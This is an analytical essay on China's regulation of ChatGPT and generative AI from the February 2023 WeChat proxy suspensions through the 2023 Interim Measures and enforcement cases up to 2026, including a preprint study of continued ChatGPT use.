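The best-supported explanation for the February instruction is that the authorities wanted to control content. ChatYuan was Chinese and had a filter, yet it went offline for much the same stated reason as the ChatGPT proxy service whose suspension notice Feng found two weeks later. In 2017, Tencent had also removed two chatbots from QQ, its other messaging app, after one reportedly told users that it dreamed of moving to the United States and the other that it did not love the Communist Party. Microsoft had made the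 first and a Chinese company the second, so being Chinese did not protect a chatbot from removal. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Al Jazeera that the authorities almost always choose information control over business opportunities when the two conflict.

ChatYuan's filter did not stop it from giving embarrassing answers during its week online. That is a good reply to the objection that regulators could have left the services running and demanded filters, like those some WeChat proxies already used to block Xi's name. A more serious weakness in the content explanation is that no regulator has publicly given content as the reason, and the link between ChatYuan's answers and its suspension is also an inference.

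The China Daily video is the main evidence that the order came from distrust of an American product. But some WeChat services had closed before the video appeared, and regulators didn't necessarily share the newspaper's argument. Xinhua had praised ChatGPT, and the science ministry spoke well of the technology that same week. Ye found Chinese firms using their partnerships with Microsoft to build OpenAI's technology into their own products, apparently without official objection. Bloomberg noted, in Caixin Global's *China’s AI Stock Frenzy Cools Amid Reported Chatbot Ban* (2023), that some of the Chinese and foreign reports about the ban had since disappeared. If officials had those reports deleted, they were not trying to rally the public against an American chatbot. ChatGPT's origin probably did matter in one practical way, because the CAC can hold Baidu, but not OpenAI, responsible for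 what its chatbot writes.

One reason to see the order as protectionist is that Chinese chatbots were receiving public support. On 13 February, Beijing's city government announced that it would help companies build rivals to ChatGPT (Matsakis, 2023, *Why China has yet to release a rival to ChatGPT*). A city white paper translated by ChinaTalk named ChatGPT as the standard to match, and the city opened more than 15,000 public datasets to AI firms. Will Duan, the founder of Proximai, told Ye that Chinese companies would probably switch to a local alternative if one were good enough, partly because of the compliance risks of using ChatGPT. Keeping ChatGPT off WeChat would add to those risks and so increase demand for a substitute.

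Chinese developers gained from ChatGPT's absence, but that was more likely a welcome side effect of the instruction than the reason for it. OpenAI was not selling ChatGPT in China, so there was little direct competition to remove. The proxy services were small, and many of their operators were Chinese. Chinese companies, which a protectionist policy would favour, also reportedly had to notify regulators before launching a chatbot. Graham Webster, who follows Chinese technology policy at Stanford, wondered how long Ernie Bot could last before somebody got it to give a forbidden answer.

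## From the instruction to the 2023 rules and their enforcement

China already had rules that covered chatbots when regulators reportedly gave the February instruction. The deep synthesis rules, which govern media that AI generates or alters, had come into force on 10 January 2023, six weeks before Nikkei Asia's story. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) points out that their timing was poor, because regulators finalised them five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

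### Older rules that already applied

The deep synthesis rules apply to text as well as to images, audio and video. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) sets out the main duties. A company that offers such a service must review users' requests and the system's output, either with software or by hand. It must not spread "fake news", and it must carry out a security assessment if the content might touch on national security or the nation's image. Companies that supply the technology behind the service must also complete an algorithm filing with the CAC.

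The CAC introduced algorithm filing slightly earlier, in rules that took effect on 1 March 2022. Those rules covered recommendation algorithms, which choose what people see in a news or video feed. A developer whose algorithm can influence public opinion tells the CAC how it trained the algorithm and on which data, and includes its own assessment of the security risks. The CAC then publishes a shortened version of the filing. Some companies had to make more than five filings for a single app because each algorithm needed its own.

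On paper, then, a WeChat proxy that passed questions to OpenAI was already a regulated service in February 2023. On 24 February, *探析生成式 AI 系列（一）* (卢, 李 and colleagues, 2023), by lawyers at Han Kun, analysed ChatGPT as a technology already regulated under China's rules on algorithms. These rules may be the "relevant laws and regulations" mentioned in ChatGPTRobot's suspension notice, though nobody has confirmed it.

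The CAC still considered the deep synthesis rules insufficient. Officials had written them mainly with deepfakes in mind, and a label helps someone who might mistake a fake video for a real one more than it helps someone reading a chatbot's answer. The rules also covered only services delivered over the internet, not AI that runs offline.

### The briefing of 24 February

The science ministry promised new rules two days after Nikkei's story. At its press briefing, Chen Jiachang, head of the ministry's high-tech department, praised the way ChatGPT-like technology handles language, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn (2023). The minister, Wang Zhigang, said that ethical concerns should not limit such technology too much, but cautioned that every technological achievement has "two sides".

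Bloomberg's *China Prepares to Police AI as ChatGPT Frenzy Spreads* (2023) reported that Wang expected the rules to take time, saying they "will come after we understand the technology". This seems to have encouraged investors. Shares in Beijing Deep Glint, which had fallen the day before, rose by more than 3%, and the chipmaker Cambricon gained 7.3%.

Wang's remarks were a poor indication of when the new rules would come, perhaps because his ministry was not in charge of them. It had not signed either of the two earlier sets of rules, and the CAC drafted the new ones. The CAC published its draft on 11 April, less than seven weeks after the briefing.

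### The draft measures

Three articles of the draft measures are relevant to anyone offering a foreign chatbot. DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, translated the full text as *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023).

Under Article 4, AI-generated content "shall reflect the Socialist Core Values" and must not subvert state power, incite separatism or contain false information. It must also be "true and accurate", which Sheehan called a potentially insurmountable hurdle, since chatbots sometimes make things up. ChatGPT's answer to Time about Xi Jinping's legitimacy, which mentioned political repression, would very likely have broken these rules.

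Article 5 makes anyone who uses generative AI to offer chat or text generation liable as the producer of the content, including anyone who provides these services through an API. For a WeChat proxy, the article therefore covers both OpenAI, which supplies the model, and the operator of the mini program. Since OpenAI is outside the CAC's reach, the operator would in practice be liable for text generated by OpenAI's model.

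Article 6 of the draft requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing before a service opens to the public. Article 20 sets fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for violations that no other law punishes, if the provider refuses to make corrections or the case is serious.

### The Interim Measures

The CAC and six other government bodies published the final rules on 13 July 2023, and the rules took effect on 15 August. The quotations below come from AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), a copy of an unofficial translation in an online collection of AI laws.

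| Subject | Draft measures | Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Developing or using generative AI to serve the public | Using generative AI to serve the public; research and internal use exempt (Article 2) |
| Responsibility for content | Provider is liable as producer, including through an API (Article 5) | Largely unchanged (Articles 9 and 22) |
| Security assessment and algorithm filing | All public services, before launch (Article 6) | Services able to influence public opinion or mobilise people (Article 17) |
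| Services from abroad | No separate clause | CAC can call for technical measures against them (Article 20) |
| Fines set by the rules themselves | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None (Article 21) |

Under the narrower Article 2, a firm that connects only its own staff to a foreign model falls outside the Interim Measures, although it still has to get past OpenAI's restrictions and the Great Firewall. PwC's *China’s Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) goes further and reads the change as limiting the rules to those who serve the public directly. That is less certain, because Article 22 still counts companies that work through "programmable interfaces" as providers. A mini program open to any WeChat user serves the public on either reading.

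Article 17 covers services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". A chatbot that discusses politics and history with anyone who asks easily fits that description. The final text omits the draft's requirement that the review come before launch. According to Data Protection Report (2023), a law firm's blog, a provider had ten working days after opening a service to file its algorithm. In practice the authorities were stricter. Feng, in *China names and shames agents offering unauthorised access to ChatGPT*, describes the rules as requiring official screening and registration before a service reaches the public.

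Article 20 is new and deals with foreign chatbots. If a service from outside mainland China breaks Chinese law, the CAC "shall notify the relevant organs to employ technical measures" against it. PwC reads this as a legal basis for the CAC to block the service. Data Protection Report reads it as letting the CAC tell the foreign provider to take the measures. PwC's reading fits the wording better, since "organs" in Chinese law are state bodies. By then the firewall had been blocking ChatGPT for more than four months, so Article 20 gave the authorities a firmer legal basis for an existing block.

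Data Protection Report also infers from Article 20 that a foreign provider that complied with Chinese law could serve China. The Interim Measures don't exclude foreign models by name. But OpenAI would have had to censor ChatGPT to Chinese standards and explain its training data to inspectors on request. It also didn't want customers in China.

### What a WeChat operator would now have to do

If the operator of the mini program that the student in Wuhan used in January 2023 had wanted to stay open that autumn, it would have counted as a provider under the Interim Measures, even though its server did little more than pass messages between users and OpenAI.

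A small business can manage some of the duties, such as signing a service agreement with registered users, setting up a way for people to complain, and keeping users' questions confidential. The duties that apply when the chatbot produces illegal content are harder to meet. The operator must stop the content, correct the problem through measures such as further training of the model, and report it to the authorities. A proxy operator can filter words but cannot retrain OpenAI's model.

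The inspection duty in Article 19 is probably the hardest for a proxy operator to meet. On request, the provider must explain where the training data came from, how people labelled it and how the algorithm works. Only OpenAI knows this in any detail, and it would have no reason to tell a reseller in a country where it forbids the use of its models. The operator could therefore hardly give the CAC the information needed for a security assessment and an algorithm filing. Its realistic choices were to switch to an approved Chinese model, close, or carry on illegally.

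The duties and the Article 21 penalties in the Interim Measures apply to providers rather than users, so the Measures did not make it an offence for the student to ask ChatGPT a question.

### How much the rules owe to February

Nikkei's sources said companies had to report to regulators before launching a chatbot, a requirement that closely resembles Article 6 of the draft. This similarity does not by itself show that the February instruction was a first version of the rules.

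Sheehan's research suggests that the rules have a longer history. In 2017 the Communist Party's main newspaper attacked Toutiao, a news app whose algorithm gave readers what interested them rather than what the party wanted them to see. In April 2018 the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks. In 2019 a viral video that swapped one actress's face for another's drew attention to deepfakes. The CAC spent the next few years turning these worries into rules, with help from technical institutes, academics and companies. Tencent popularised the term "deep synthesis" as a milder substitute for "deepfakes".

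Article 6 took both of its requirements from earlier rules. It cites by name the recommendation rules for the filing and separate, existing provisions for the security assessment. In February 2023 regulators may only have been reminding companies of duties that the deep synthesis rules had imposed the month before. If so, the February requirement and Article 6 are similar because they share a source, and one need not have led to the other.

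ChatGPT, on the other hand, clearly affected the rules. Sheehan says its leap in performance and the public interest that followed prompted the draft. Without ChatGPT, the CAC would probably have spent longer trying out the deep synthesis rules before replacing them. The draft also put more emphasis on text and training data, which matter more for chatbots than for face-swapping apps.

The Toutiao case is a better model for the instruction itself, because there too regulators acted against particular companies first and wrote general rules later. More than three years passed between the download ban and the draft rules on recommendation algorithms. After the ChatGPT instruction, draft rules followed in less than two months, because the CAC could reuse the filing system and much of the text from the earlier rules. The February instruction was most likely a stopgap while officials worked on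 the draft, but no official has described it that way.

### The first approvals and the first penalties

Chinese companies soon began to pass the review. Baidu had released Ernie Bot on 16 March 2023 only to people with invitation codes, and opened it to everyone on 31 August, 16 days after the Interim Measures took effect. *Where there's a will there's a way* (Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy, 2024) calls it the first major language model legally available in China. People who had lost a WeChat proxy for ChatGPT in February could now use a legal but heavily censored substitute.

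Penalties for selling access to ChatGPT came later. In July 2024 the CAC's branch in Chongqing, a city in south-western China, named the Nanchuan District Rongcheng Network Technology Studio, which ran more than ten websites. According to Feng, the studio had provided ChatGPT "without going through a safety assessment", a failure covered by Article 17. Officials summoned its representatives and ordered them to cut off access immediately. Feng mentions no fine, which is consistent with Article 21 of the Interim Measures, under which penalties begin with warnings and orders to correct the problem where no other law sets a penalty. The CAC and local authorities had punished several other website operators for similar services in the first half of the year.

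OpenAI tightened its own restrictions in the same month. On 9 July 2024 it began blocking API traffic from countries and territories it did not support, including mainland China, Hong Kong and Macau. Bao and colleagues describe this as a response to the API requests it kept detecting from China. Proxy operators now faced pressure from both the Chinese authorities and OpenAI, although an operator with a server abroad and an account in a supported country might still avoid detection by OpenAI.

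### The "ChatGPT Online" fine

The best-documented penalty is for an account already on WeChat before the February instruction became public. On 10 February 2023, *Chinese Firms Tap ChatGPT’s Popularity With Copycat Versions* (Lv and Ge, 2023) named Shanghai Shangyun Network Technology as the operator of "ChatGPT Online". *ChatGPT knock-offs sweet talk China’s questioners* (Wu) reported that the service offered four free conversations, then paid packages costing up to 1,000 yuan for a year of unlimited use.

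Almost three years later, on 6 February 2026, China's market regulator announced a fine of 62,692.70 yuan (about $9,000) against the company. National Law Review's translation of the announcement, *China's State Administration for Market Regulation Releases Five Typical Cases* (2026), calls the company "Entropy Cloud". Sia.az's *China fines firms for fake ChatGPT and DeepSeek services*, a repost of a South China Morning Post report, calls it Shanghai Shangyun, but the fine is identical, so this is the same firm.

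The announcement does not say when officials in Shanghai's Xuhui district imposed the fine, and *Riding the Coattails of ChatGPT?* (2026), an April analysis by the law firm Kangxin Partners, says only that it happened "recently". The officials applied the 2019 version of the competition law. An amended version took effect in October 2025, so the conduct probably happened before then, and the fine may have too.

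The regulator punished the company for misleading customers. The company gave its account a picture very similar to OpenAI's logo and called it the "Chinese version of ChatGPT". In the announcement, the regulator did not accuse the company of offering an unapproved AI service, although the investigators found that it sent questions to OpenAI's API. Wu had written that the replies from such copycats did not come from the real ChatGPT. Both claims can be true, because in early February 2023 the API offered OpenAI's older models but not yet ChatGPT's own.

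The case is weak evidence of a campaign against American AI, because the same announcement included fines of 5,000 and 30,000 yuan for two companies that had traded on the name of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. The fine in the ChatGPT case was larger but still small, equal to the price of about 63 yearly subscriptions to the account.

### Did people stop using ChatGPT?

Chinese scientists, at least, kept using ChatGPT. Bao and colleagues looked for traces of it in the abstracts of preprints, which are papers posted online before a journal accepts them. ChatGPT's early versions overused certain words, such as "delve" and "intricate". The researchers took abstracts from before ChatGPT's release, had ChatGPT polish them, and trained a classifier to tell the originals from the polished versions. They then ran the classifier on preprints from arXiv, BioRxiv and MedRxiv, three large servers for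 scientific papers.

By August 2023 the classifier flagged about 22.3% of preprints from China, against 11.1% from countries where OpenAI allowed ChatGPT. The classifier's error rate cannot explain the gap, because it wrongly flagged between 2% and 4.5% of papers from before ChatGPT existed, at similar rates for countries with and without access. Ernie Bot cannot explain it either, since the public could not yet use it.

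However, the researchers found no statistically significant difference in use between countries with and without access in the first ten weeks after ChatGPT's release, up to 5 February 2023. Over the whole study period, which ran to March 2024, use in countries without access was 7.9 percentage points higher on the two biomedical servers and 2.2 points higher on arXiv. More than 80% of the preprints from countries without access came from China. The gap therefore opened mostly after the February instruction and the firewall's block in March, the opposite of what one would expect if those steps had kept scientists away from ChatGPT.

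Restrictions might still have reduced use. Chinese scientists often have to publish in English, so they have more reason than Americans to let a chatbot polish their writing, and they might have used it even more without restrictions. To test this, Bao and colleagues compared only Asian countries where English is not an official language. Use was again higher where OpenAI barred access, by 2.2 points. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because countries such as China and South Korea differ in many other ways.

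The findings also offer little evidence about the people whom the February instruction affected most. The researchers acknowledge that scientists are unusually motivated and may be better at finding workarounds. They cite studies of digital piracy suggesting that restrictions can deter casual users even when they do not stop determined ones. WeChat proxies served casual users, and nobody seems to have measured how many of those users gave up.

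More recent evidence shows that use continued but not how common it was. Feng reported in 2024 that some Chinese developers and companies were using VPNs to reach unregistered AI services. The people behind the covert campaign that OpenAI reported in June 2026, who were probably in China, also used VPNs to reach ChatGPT.

### Enforcement by 2026

ChatGPT remained outside the Chinese system in 2026, with OpenAI's own restrictions and the firewall's block both still in place.

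Recent penalties in Chongqing have concerned both what chatbots produce and who may offer them. In December 2025, MLex's *Chinese AI platform penalized for cybersecurity lapses, illegal content* reported that regulators had penalised a platform in the city's Rongchang district. The operator had not set up the required security and moderation systems, and the platform's chat function had generated prohibited material. MLex's *China's Chongqing penalizes AI providers for illegal generative services, content violations*, an undated summary, reports that local regulators penalised four AI providers under the generative AI rules and the Cybersecurity Law.

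The CAC has also continued to regulate particular kinds of AI. On 27 December 2025 it published draft rules for services that imitate human personalities and form emotional bonds with users. Two lawyers at Han Kun noted that the draft covers services offered to the public in China without saying where the provider must be based. Read literally, it would apply to foreign companion chatbots as well as Chinese ones.
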